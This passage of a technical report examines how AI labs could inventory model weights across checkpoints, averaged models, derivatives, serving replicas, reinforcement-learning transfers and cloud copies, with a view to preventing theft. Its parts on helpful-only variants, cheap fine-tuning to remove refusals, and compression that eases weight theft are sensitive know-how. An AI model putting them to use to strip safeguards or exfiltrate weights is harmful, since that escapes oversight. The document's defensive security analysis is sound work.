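Similar methods are now common in published designs. Google kept redundant copies in memory instead of periodically saving to storage when it trained the first Gemini models, according to an excerpt from its technical report in HackerNoon's *Gemini A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models Training Infrastructure*. The share of time its largest job spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97%. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a hybrid in which each worker quickly writes its state to the machine's own memory and a background program then moves it to shared storage. The memory required is also falling. *FFTrainer* (2025) leaves out redundant parts of the state and needs 19% as much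 memory as the GEMINI checkpointing system for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta go further, dividing a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs into groups of several thousand, each of which trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. After every step the groups combine their results, so they all have the same weights. When one group fails, the others carry on, and the recovering group fetches the current state directly from their GPUs within tens of seconds. Such a run has several complete copies of the state, which can be in different buildings, before it saves anything to disk. It also moves a full set of weights between machines as part of normal operation.

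The number of copies in memory depends on how the engineers have arranged the run. The engineers who pre-trained the largest K2-Horizon model spread one copy of the state across all the GPUs, so there was no spare. However many copies there are, the weights change with every step. Salpekar and colleagues report about 20 seconds for a normal step, which would give about 390,000 successive versions in 90 days. A lab needs to know which machines hold the current version and whether any others are running the software that keeps copies in memory, but it doesn't need a list of every version.

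### Which checkpoints are worth guarding

A checkpoint is valuable for what it can do now and for the computation it saves someone who would otherwise have to train that far. The value of that saving grows roughly in line with the computation already used. Capability changes less regularly, as the scores that *K2-Horizon* publishes for its largest model show. After pre-training, the team trained the model in four further stages, which it calls mid-training, on longer and more carefully chosen texts. The table gives the model's score in per cent at the end of each stage and the share of all pre-training and mid-training text it had seen by then.

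| Test | Stage 1 (95% of text) | Stage 2 (98%) | Stage 3 (99%) | Stage 4 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 81.3 | 89.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 85.8 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

The model had almost all of its general knowledge by the end of the first stage, but its science score rose by another 14 points after that. About half of that gain came in the last stage, from just over 1% of the text, so the kind of text evidently matters as well as the amount. Every checkpoint from the last few per cent of a run deserves nearly the same protection as the final one. Someone who obtained the stage 1 checkpoint would have an already strong model and would need relatively little computation to finish it.

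Scores can also fall temporarily. While training a smaller model with 3.7 billion parameters, the K2 team found that the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had dropped by about 28 points at the checkpoint 20,000 steps into mid-training. The training loss looked normal, and by the next test the score was higher than before the drop. This is a problem for rules that depend on capability, such as the EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a public one, or the thresholds in the SL5 draft. A lab that tested only the bad checkpoint could conclude that it didn't need protection, although a little more training would restore its score. It would be safer to give each checkpoint the same protection as its neighbours in the run.

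### Averaging checkpoints

Several checkpoints from the same run can also produce a model that is better than any of them. The method is to take the average of each weight:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)/k

Averaging checkpoints works because training is noisy. With a constant step size, the weights near the end of a run keep jittering around good values. Suppose that a weight's best value is w*, that each checkpoint misses it by an independent random error with variance σ², and that the loss rises by ½h(w − w*)², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. A single checkpoint then has an expected extra loss of ½hσ². The average of *k* checkpoints has an error with variance σ²/k, so its expected extra loss is ½hσ²/k, or a quarter as much with four checkpoints. The gain in a real run is smaller, because errors in checkpoints from the same run are not fully independent and the loss is not an exact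 parabola.

Labs average checkpoints for their main models. Meta produced the final pre-trained Llama 3 by averaging checkpoints from the last phase of pre-training, when it was reducing the step size to zero. The *K2-Horizon* team never reduced the step size during pre-training of its five larger models and relied on averaging instead. It began mid-training of the largest model from the average of four checkpoints. These choices are good evidence that both teams expected the average to be better than the last checkpoint, though they don't show how much better.

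An averaged model is easy to overlook in an inventory because the run never passed through that state, so a log of saves has no entry for it. Making one takes very little time and no training. The checkpoints used in the average are easy to overlook too. The K2 team averaged four, from steps 235,500, 237,000, 238,500 and 240,000 of the second phase of pre-training. Only the last falls on the usual 5,000-step grid for milestones, so a list of milestones could have omitted the other three.

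### Hard cases

If a lab cancels a run at 80% completion, perhaps because a newer design looks better, the last checkpoint still clearly meets the definition, since it works as a model and training can resume from it. It also contains the results of four-fifths of the planned computation. In a run like K2-Horizon's, where the step size stays constant, a finished state is not technically different from an unfinished one. The team could have averaged its checkpoints and moved on to mid-training at 80%. The files remain after the lab loses interest in the project, and they are probably more likely to be forgotten than those of a successful run.

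A base model is what a lab has after pre-training, and after mid-training if there is any, but before the post-training that turns it into a product. It is among the most security-sensitive items on the list, even if researchers may think of it as an intermediate result, because it has most of the final model's abilities and no dedicated training to refuse dangerous requests. Base models used to be hard to use because they tended to continue a text instead of answering a question, but this is less true now. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before post-training began, because the team had included conversations and examples of tool use in mid-training. A lab can also develop many different models from one base model. The K2 team trained five specialised models from this checkpoint before merging them.

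An abandoned branch can form when the loss suddenly jumps and engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there. *K2-Horizon* reports that this happened 40 times in pre-training its largest model, not counting restarts from the latest checkpoint. In one case, the loss jumped at step 84,114, and the run continued to step 84,547 before the team went back to step 82,001. With saves every 250 steps, the abandoned branch would have contained about ten checkpoints, including eight from before the jump that were probably fine. The second attempt then saved its own checkpoints at the same step numbers, with different weights, so a label such as "phase 1, step 84,000" can refer to two models. The new file may have overwritten the old one, but the lab may still have both if it had already uploaded the first to another storage system. An inventory needs the hash, or at least a number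 for each attempt, to tell the two checkpoints apart.

Many branches leave no checkpoint. The same run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 because the loss kept jumping at around step 200,520. Attempts that ended there never reached the next scheduled save.

A checkpoint without its optimizer state belongs in the inventory like any other. The training program might refuse to load it in the normal way, but the loss is only a small inconvenience to someone who wants to continue training, and it doesn't affect someone who only wants to run the model. The K2 team deliberately discarded the optimizer state of its largest model halfway through pre-training, when it changed the mix of data. It started the second phase from the weights alone and raised the step size gradually over the first 1,000 steps, about 0.4% of the phase's 240,000, while Adam built up new averages.

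The last case is one shard of a checkpoint split into a thousand. For a trillion-parameter model, it would be about 14 GB, including 2 GB of 16-bit weights. It isn't enough to run the model or resume training, so it is not a checkpoint under the definition used here, though the full set clearly is. Whether 999 shards count depends on what the missing one contained, and there is no fixed number at which the shards become a model. An inventory that listed only complete sets would omit the 999. A lab can avoid choosing a threshold by recording every shard as part of its checkpoint and counting how many are stored in each location.

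## Derivatives: when a changed copy is still the same model

Labs rarely use a checkpoint exactly as the training run saved it. Engineers compress it to run on fewer accelerators, train it further for a particular job, or combine it with other models. The result is a derivative, a model or file made by changing existing weights. The training run's log of saves doesn't cover derivatives, because engineers make most of them after the run ends, often on other machines. Whoever keeps the inventory has to decide whether each derivative is a new item or another copy of an old one.

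### How derivatives are made, and how large they are

The sizes below are for a model with 405 billion parameters, like Meta's largest Llama 3, which takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse scale. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the program takes a small group of weights, say 32 of them, finds the one furthest from zero, and divides its size by 7 to get a step *s*. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps, *q*, and later restores an approximate weight, ŵ:

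q = round(w/s), ŵ = s·q

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70, and the group also includes 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. The step is 0.1, so the stored numbers are 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the restored weights are 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from these numbers. The file is about 203 GB, plus 13 GB for the steps if each takes 8 bits.

Compression can go further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to what they count as a sixteenth of its size, while keeping nearly all of its benchmark accuracy. Based on the bits per parameter they report, the fraction is nearer a fourteenth. They only partly tested larger models, so a frontier model might compress more or less well.

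A full fine-tune can change every weight, and the result is as large as the original. During training, the complete state, including the optimizer's values, is about 5.7 TB, so a fine-tuning job can leave behind its own series of large checkpoints.

An adapter is a much cheaper way to fine-tune. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

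W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that scales the change. Training adjusts *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For many tasks this works nearly as well as changing every weight.

Some of the tables in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million weights. With *r* = 16, the two thin tables together have 16 × (16,384 + 16,384) = 524,288 numbers, one for every 512 in the original. Each of the model's 126 layers has seven large tables of various shapes. An adapter for all of them has about 623 million numbers and takes up 1.25 GB, about 650 times less than the model. Engineers can add the product BA to the weights permanently, which produces another 810 GB file, or they can keep the adapter separate, which lets a server hold one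 base model and switch between hundreds of adapters.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Setting half of them to zero, wherever they are, saves less than half the space, because the file must also record which ones remain. If that record takes one extra bit per weight, the file would be 456 GB. Removing whole layers, or whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model such as Mistral Large 4, saves space in proportion to the weights removed and leaves an ordinary, smaller model with a different architecture. Engineers usually train a pruned model a little more to recover some of the lost accuracy.

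Merging combines models of the same architecture weight by weight and gives a file the size of one parent. A plain average works for separate fine-tunes as it does for checkpoints from one run. Another common method starts from the base model w₀ and adds part of the change that each fine-tune made:

w = w₀ + λ₁(w₁ − w₀) + λ₂(w₂ − w₀)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to include. Merging usually works only if the parents share a fairly recent ancestor. Reordering a model's intermediate values, and rearranging its weights to match, produces a copy that gives the same answers. But averaging that copy with the original would combine weights that have unrelated functions, and the result would probably be useless.

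Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". For each passage *x*, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ p_T(y|x) · log p_S(y|x)

where the sum runs over every possible next token *y*, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Engineers inside the lab can use all of the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text that a customer normally sees. The student can be any size. With 8 billion parameters it would take up 16 GB, a fiftieth as much as the teacher.

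A student model trained from random weights contains none of the teacher's weights, so strictly speaking it is not a derivative. It still belongs in the inventory as a separate model, and its entry should name the teacher because the student may have most of the teacher's ability in the field the engineers cared about.

### Variants without refusals

A lab can make a "helpful-only" variant for internal testing in two ways. It can leave the refusal examples out of post-training, so the variant branches off before the product exists. Or it can train the finished product to stop refusing, so the variant is derived from the product. Either way, the variant's weights are the same size as the product's, unless the lab stores the change as an adapter of about a gigabyte.

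The size and architecture of such a file don't distinguish it from the product, and its scores on ordinary tests will probably be close to the product's. If someone saves it under an uninformative name, the only way to identify it later is to load it and give it requests that the product would decline. An inventory should therefore record what safety training each version has had, ideally with the result of a refusal test.

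A lab is also likely to have several of these variants. A test of what a model could do without refusals is informative only if the variant is about as capable as the model it represents, so a lab that tests each major version will need a new variant each time. The old variants become less useful for testing but remain just as dangerous.

### Four tests of sameness

The strictest test is whether two files have identical bytes. Every derivative fails it, so it is no help with relatives.

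Under a test of descent, two models instead count as the same if one descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through a chain of changes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this history as a tree, with a pre-trained model at the root and an arrow from parent to child for every round of fine-tuning. Each model except the root has exactly one parent. The paper assumes that researchers have every model in the tree, including all intermediate generations. That simplification is reasonable for a technical problem, but a lab worried about unrecorded copies can't rely on it.

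Descent also sets no natural limit on how much a model can change. If a lab trains an old model for as long again as its original run, the new model may have little in common with the old one in practice, but it is still a descendant.

One can test whether two models behave similarly by giving them the same prompts and measuring the average difference between their output probabilities. The models count as the same if this difference is below some limit ε. The result depends on the prompts, since a helpful-only variant may be almost identical to the product on ordinary questions and completely different on the few that the product declines. It also depends on which model the others are compared with, because A can be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are further apart than ε. Someone therefore has to choose a reference model before sorting models into groups by behaviour.

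Two models have comparable capability if they can do the same things about equally well. Unrelated models from rival labs can pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that two models are the same. But of the four tests, it is the most relevant to how much harm a theft could do, and the EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a public one depends on it.

The table applies the tests to some ordinary derivatives and to four harder cases.

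| Comparison | Identical bytes | Descent | Similar behaviour | Comparable capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version and its original | No | Yes | Nearly | Usually |
| Helpful-only variant and the product | No | Yes | Except where the product refuses | Yes, and higher on tasks the product declines |
| Distilled student and its teacher | No | Only through the teacher's outputs | Partly | Usually lower |
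| Adapter without its base, and the adapted model | No | Yes | Cannot run alone | None alone |
| File of differences, and the newer model | No | Yes | Cannot run alone | None alone |
| Average of two models, and either parent | No | Yes, from both | Varies | Often similar or better |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes, if the safeguards are outside the weights | Yes | Except where the safeguards act | Yes, with the safeguards off |

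An adapter works only when combined with its base model, so its sensitivity depends on who has access to the base. If the base is public, anyone who obtains the adapter effectively has the complete fine-tuned model. If the base is secret, an outsider can do almost nothing with the adapter, but an employee with access to the base could use a 1.25 GB adapter file to turn it into the helpful-only variant. The adapter's inventory entry should include the hash of its base, because the adapter works properly only with those exact weights.

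A file of differences, D = w_new − w_old, is similar but works in both directions. Adding D to the old model gives the new one, and subtracting it from the new model gives the old one. The file is as large as either model before compression, but it compresses well because most of the differences after fine-tuning are small. Suppose a company publishes one version of a model and keeps another for selected partners, as Mistral has done with Large 4. If the two share an architecture, a file of the differences needs the same protection as the partners' version, because anyone can combine it with the published version to get the partners' version. A file of differences between two secret models is much less useful to someone who has neither.

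An average of two models has two parents, so it doesn't fit into a tree in which each model has one. Anyone with the average and one parent can also work out the other parent, apart from rounding errors, because if w̄ = (a + b)/2, then b = 2w̄ − a. A lab that averages a secret model with a public one should therefore treat the average as it would the secret model, even if the average does badly on tests.

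According to published accounts, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards. If those safeguards are filters and monitoring that run alongside the model, both products could use the same weights file. The inventory would then need one entry for the weights, listing both services that use them, and a thief who copied the weights from a Fable server would also have Mythos. This would be the reverse of the Mistral Large 4 case, in which one name covered two sets of weights. If some of the safeguards come from training, there are two sets of weights, and the lab has to record which server holds which.

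Descent is the best of the four tests for deciding what belongs on the list, because it is the only one that includes adapters and files of weight differences. It is a poor guide to how much protection each item needs, since a tiny student model and a full-size helpful-only variant may descend from the same training run. The level of protection should depend on an estimate of the item's capability, including what it could do when combined with other items the same person can access.

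### Where the law draws the line

EU law mainly uses descent to decide whether a company's changed version of its own model is still the same model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities starts. Anything the provider later develops from that run, or has someone else develop for it, is part of the same model. The Commission says it reads "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

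The broad reading is sensible for a regulator. It spares a lab from writing new documentation for every 4-bit version, and it prevents a lab from fine-tuning a model, calling the result new, and starting with a clean record. But it makes the legal count of models almost useless for an inventory. The milestones from K2-Horizon's largest run, the five specialised models the team later trained, and any compressed versions of the result would all count as one model. The Code of Practice counts each version separately when it compares private models with public ones, so a lab in the EU has to track both meanings of "model".

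The status of a distilled student is less clear. The Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a "model", which suggests that the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle. But a student with its own large pre-training run could equally be a new model, because a lifecycle begins with such a run. Smaller experimental runs before the main one appear to fall outside the model's lifecycle, although they also produce weights.

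When a different company modifies the model, however, it takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

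Few modifications use anywhere near a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train its largest Llama 3 model, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 500,000 times less. Removing a model's refusals takes fine-tuning on about this scale, so it could greatly increase the risk while using very little compute.

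The Commission has some answers to this objection. Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. It also describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking and accepts that few modifications may meet it at present. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. The threshold is meant to determine who has to document and assess a modified model, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide which derivatives a lab should list.

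When a customer fine-tunes a model through a lab's API, the customer supplies the data, but the lab usually runs the training and keeps the resulting weights or adapter. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them has modified the model. Control should decide whether the lab inventories these files, because they are on its machines whoever the legal modifier is.

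The United States briefly adopted a threshold for the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export classification, 4E091, for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls apply to particular items sent abroad, so under a classification like this an exporter has to know whether a changed copy is still the controlled model. A 4-bit version still results from the training run that crossed the threshold. An adapter contains only numbers from a small amount of later training, and a compute threshold alone doesn't determine whether it counts as part of the larger model.

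State laws add little on internal variants. Transformer identifies three state frameworks that deal with internal use, in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. It requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but doesn't specify what the description must contain. A lab could presumably comply without listing any of its helpful-only variants.

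### How fast family trees grow

The best evidence on how quickly derivatives accumulate comes from public models. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, lets uploaders record which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to study family trees among 1.86 million models. One tree, for IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model (13 quantized versions and five fine-tunes), and all later generations came from two of those fine-tunes.

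That pattern is common. Laufer and colleagues found that quantized models and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have other models derived from them. Most model families are broad and shallow, but some lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models produced by two or more rounds of derivation.

The largest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Qwen had more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes an August report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives and growth of roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. The increase since the March report implies a faster rate, around 250 a day, so the two counts may have used different rules or cut-off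 dates. Alibaba put the figure at more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026).

Some of this spread must come from disagreement about what counts as a derivative. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) count more strictly than most. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and files that people have merely repackaged to run on their own computers. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Their filter is imperfect, and they attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam.

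All of these counts rely on voluntary declarations, so they miss any model whose maker didn't name its parent. The records also get worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document describing the model, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicated that they were generated automatically.

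Researchers also run into missing lineage records. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses lineage to predict how well models perform, sorts models into fine-tuned, merged and "other", a category that includes both base models and models with incomplete or missing lineage. An inventory should separate these two groups, because base models have no parent to record and only the gaps in the records need investigating.

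### Why a closed lab's tree may differ

No closed lab is known to have published a full family tree of its models, but ByteDance's figures give some idea of the scale. Its platform had 69,000 post-training jobs in six months, or about 380 a day, which is nearly twice the rate at which people add Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face. The two rates are not directly comparable, because some jobs fail or leave nothing worth keeping, while others save many checkpoints. Hugging Face also includes only what people chose to publish, whereas a lab has to account for experiments that nobody would bother to upload.

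Merges are probably more common in a lab's tree than among public models. Laufer and colleagues found that public merges are much rarer than other derivatives, but Meta and the K2-Horizon team both used averaging, a form of merging, to produce their main models. An inventory must therefore allow several parents per entry, which makes the record a directed graph instead of a tree.

Public derivatives are also mostly small. According to Hugging Face, the median size of a downloaded model in 2025 was 406 million parameters, which is less than 1 GB at 16 bits. By comparison, 200 full fine-tunes of a trillion-parameter model would take up 400 TB. Saving that many every day would take up 146 PB a year, more than half the capacity of the storage system Meta used for Llama 3. A lab with very large models has good reason to use adapters where it can, and to delete most of its full fine-tunes. Deleting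 a model leaves a gap in its family, so its entry should stay in the record, marked as deleted, as long as any of its descendants exist.

A lab has an advantage over Hugging Face because it runs the machines that train its models. Its training software could automatically record the hashes of the parent and the result for every job, instead of relying on researchers to fill in a form. This would give the lab a much better family tree than any public one, although it would still omit models made with other software or on machines outside the system.

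## Running copies: caches, host memory and accelerators

A family tree shows which versions of a model exist, but not how many machines hold each one. A model has to be in the memory of one or more accelerators to answer a request, and loading it there usually leaves other copies along the way. Software makes nearly all of these copies automatically, and some last only a few minutes.

### From central storage to an answer

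Suppose a lab wants to serve a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or about 1 TB. It keeps the weights in a central object store, a service such as Amazon's S3 that holds files and delivers them over a network. If the lab has servers in several parts of the world, it copies the file to a store in each region, because long-distance links are slower. A server then downloads the weights to its own solid-state disk. To start the model, a serving program reads the weights from the disk into host memory, the memory of the server's main processor, and loads each accelerator's share into that accelerator's memory. The accelerators then compute answers using only the copy in their own memory.

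| Where the weights are | After the serving program restarts | After the power goes off | Who typically administers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central object store | Still there | Still there | Storage team or cloud company |
| Regional object store | Still there | Still there | Storage team or cloud company |
| Server's local disk | Still there | Still there | Team that runs the servers |
| Host memory | Gone, unless another program holds them | Gone | Serving software |
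| Accelerator memory | Gone, unless another program holds them | Gone | Serving software |

The copy on the local disk saves a download at each restart, but reading it is still slow. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), by developers of the open-source serving program SGLang, timed the start-up of a trillion-parameter model on a server with eight GPUs. Reading the weights from the local disk took 495 of the 527 seconds. The developers therefore wrote a cache program that loads the weights into GPU memory once and keeps them there when the serving program stops. A new serving program can then start using the weights in 0.63 seconds. If the cache program crashes, any serving program already running keeps the weights, and the GPU frees the memory only after both have exited.

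Several serving programs can also share one copy in this way. A lab that estimated its number of copies by counting serving programs would count two services that share a set of weights as two copies, and it would miss weights that the cache program holds with no service attached.

A new server may not need to download the weights from the object store either. LMSYS (2025) described a way to load the model DeepSeek-R1 in seconds from the GPUs of a server already running it. *Checkpoint Engine*, a program from the Chinese lab Moonshot, can send weights to a new server from the host memory of existing ones. The object store's download log would record the first server but none of the servers that copied the weights from it.

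### Counting replicas

A replica is one complete set of weights loaded and ready to answer requests. If a lab has 100,000 accelerators, all serving the same model in groups of eight, it has 12,500 replicas. With groups of four, which are enough for the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, it would have 25,000.

The caches add more copies. If each group of eight is one server, with a second copy on its disk and a third in its host memory, the total is 37,500 copies. At 1 TB each, they take up 37.5 PB, not counting the object stores or any backups.

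These numbers change constantly. If demand falls at night and the lab moves 30% of its servers to research jobs over six hours, it would lose 3,750 replicas, about ten a minute, and get them back in the morning. Replacing the model with a new version over an hour would change about 208 replicas a minute, and both versions would be running until the end. Hardware failures would have a much smaller effect on these numbers. At the rate engineers have seen in training, one of the 100,000 accelerators would fail about every 18 minutes and take down its group of eight. Restarting the replica from disk would take around nine minutes.

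A list of replicas therefore describes where they were at one moment. Scanning 12,500 servers also takes time, and if a replica moves during the scan, the lab may count it twice or miss it.

The copies on disk are easier to list but easier to overlook. In the example, 8,750 replicas would be running in the middle of the night, but the other 3,750 servers might still have the model on disk while they ran something else. Any lab would have a dashboard of running replicas, but it would not show those copies.

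It makes more sense to record which servers may hold which versions and to log every time a server loads or releases a set of weights. The lab could then work out how many copies existed at any past minute. For the log to be complete, the serving software would have to record copies that came from other servers as well as from the object store, and the lab would have to log deletions from disk separately.

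### Copies made by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a common part of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that generating the attempts can take more than 90% of the total time. Labs therefore often use separate machines for it, and those machines need the new weights whenever training updates the model.

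If a moderately large training run uses 100 replicas to generate attempts and the weights change every ten minutes, the lab installs 14,400 copies a day but never has many more than 100 at once. Prime Intellect, an American company that trains models on machines in many places, describes transfers of several terabytes after every training step for the largest models.

Engineers have worked to speed up these transfers because expensive accelerators may sit idle until they finish. The table compares loading from a local disk with results from *Checkpoint Engine*, LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). *INTELLECT-2* describes SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's system for sending weights over the internet.

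| Method | Size of weights | Destination | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local disk, LMSYS | About 1 TB | 1 replica on 8 GPUs | 8 minutes |
| *Checkpoint Engine* | About 1 TB | 16 replicas on 256 GPUs | 16 seconds |
| Direct transfer, LMSYS | About 1 TB | 8 replicas on 256 GPUs | 7 seconds |
| SHARDFLY, Xiao and colleagues | About 60 GB | Test cluster of up to 32 GPUs | 0.3 seconds |
| SHARDCAST, Jaghouar and colleagues | 62 GB | Contributors' machines, over the internet | 14 minutes |

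Making many copies takes hardly longer than making one. Moonshot's program updated a single replica in 14 seconds and 16 replicas in 16 seconds. An alarm triggered only by large transfers would be useless inside such a cluster.

The new weights often overwrite the old ones in the same memory. In the method Xiao and colleagues study, training and generation both pause until every machine has the complete new version. During the transfer, a machine holds part of the old version and part of the new one. Afterwards, the old version is gone unless the lab saved it as a checkpoint. The receiving machines may store the weights at 8 bits while the training machines keep them at 16, so the two copies have different hashes even though they are the same version.

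Some of the faster methods need extra copies. LMSYS cut the transfer time for Moonshot's model from 53 seconds to 7 by setting aside 32 GB of host memory for each of the 256 GPUs used in training, a total of 8 TB, which is enough for eight copies of the model. The contents of this memory change during the transfer as the program prepares different pieces for different machines, so the number of complete copies it holds depends on when they are counted.

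The set of machines also changes. Xiao and colleagues cite one system that adds machines as the model's answers get longer, and another that borrows GPUs from servers that handle customer requests. The same server could therefore hold the released model in the morning and an unreleased version in the afternoon.

### A live list of copies

ByteDance has built something close to an inventory of these copies, although for a different purpose. In its TensorHub system, a central server tracks which machines have weights in memory but stores no weights itself. A machine that needs a version sends a request to the central server, which directs it to the least busy machine that has that version. The records have three levels (version, replica and shard), and a single command lists every available version with the names of its replicas. After a transfer, machines also check each table of weights against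 a checksum, a number that serves the same purpose as a hash.

The list would have gaps if used for security. A machine has to withdraw its copy from the list before changing it, but the old weights stay in memory until new ones overwrite them. If a machine fails to send its regular signal in time, the central server removes the whole replica from the list, although a machine with a broken network connection could still hold its weights. If the central server fails, its replacement starts with an empty list and waits for machines to register again.

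None of this matters much to ByteDance, which only needs to find a working source for a recent version. Ye and colleagues designed the system for machines that can disappear at any time, including idle ones that their usual owners can reclaim without notice. To turn it into an inventory, a lab would have to keep a permanent log and mark a missing replica as "unaccounted for" instead of deleting its record.

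TensorHub can also send weights to other data centres. One machine in each receiving data centre fetches each new version over the slower link between sites, and other machines there then copy from it. The SL5 draft's limits on Weight Enclaves would rule this out.

Companies can make transfers between sites much smaller by sending only the differences between successive versions. Fireworks AI, which sells training and serving, describes this method in *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* and reports that the differences averaged 20.3 GiB (about 22 GB), or 2% of a full checkpoint. They are small because a single step of reinforcement learning changes most weights too little to alter their 16-bit values. Anyone who holds one full version and receives every later file of differences can reconstruct every later version. An inventory that listed only full transfers would therefore show an old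 version on a machine that had the latest.

Prime Intellect's 2025 run went further by using outsiders' machines. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its own cluster while contributors around the world generated the attempts. Relay servers passed on the weights, kept the last five versions (about 310 GB in all) and accepted connections only from machines currently taking part. Each contributor's machine hashed the file it received and discarded it if the hash was wrong. Prime Intellect published the finished model, so it had little to lose if a contributor kept a copy. With a secret model, the relay servers' logs could show who had downloaded each version but not who had deleted it.

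### Copies on other companies' servers

Closed labs also send weights outside, mainly to cloud companies that sell access to their models. According to *Data protection*, a page in AWS's documentation for its Bedrock service, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of each provider's software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. There is one account per provider in every region where Bedrock is available, and providers cannot access these accounts. The documentation calls the copied material "inference and training software", which must include the weights for Bedrock to run the model from those accounts.

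The arrangement protects Amazon's customers, because the lab that made the model can't read their prompts. It also prevents the lab from checking its own weights. The lab's inventory can record the version it delivered, the hash and the date, but the number of replicas, disk caches and backups is in Amazon's records.

Amazon has said more about access to customers' data than about access to weights. Bedrock runs all its models on an engine called Mantle, and AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says the company has eliminated any technical means for its operators to access customer data, which covers prompts and answers. For the services that handle weights, AWS describes signed attestation, which lets someone verify what software those services are running. This is useful, but it is not a promise that no Amazon employee can read the weights.

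Google and Microsoft also offer other companies' models through their clouds, and their terms may differ from Amazon's. A lab would need to ask each cloud company who administers the copies, whether it makes additional copies, and what happens to all of them when the contract ends. The contracts that would answer these questions are mostly confidential. For its inventory, the lab would also need the right to see the cloud company's records, or at least to have an auditor check them.

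### Copies on researchers' machines

Thiergart (2025) said in a May conference talk, *Security*, that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected labs to cut back on this and keep weights only in data centres. Her remark doesn't show how common the practice was, or whether the weights belonged to the labs' best models.

A 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model fits on the disk of many laptops, although a laptop would run it far too slowly for it to be much use. Such a copy is harder to track than thousands of replicas in a data centre, because the lab's serving software didn't put it there and has no record of it.

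### What stays in memory

When a program finishes with some memory, it normally marks the space as free. The data stays there until something overwrites or clears it, or the power goes off. This matters when different users share a machine, as they do in most clouds and in ByteDance's pool of idle GPUs.

The best-known example is LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. It affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not Nvidia's. One program could read data that another had left in a small working area of the chip, and Trail of Bits used this to reconstruct a language model's answers. The manufacturers have since issued or announced fixes, in software for some chips and in newer hardware for others.

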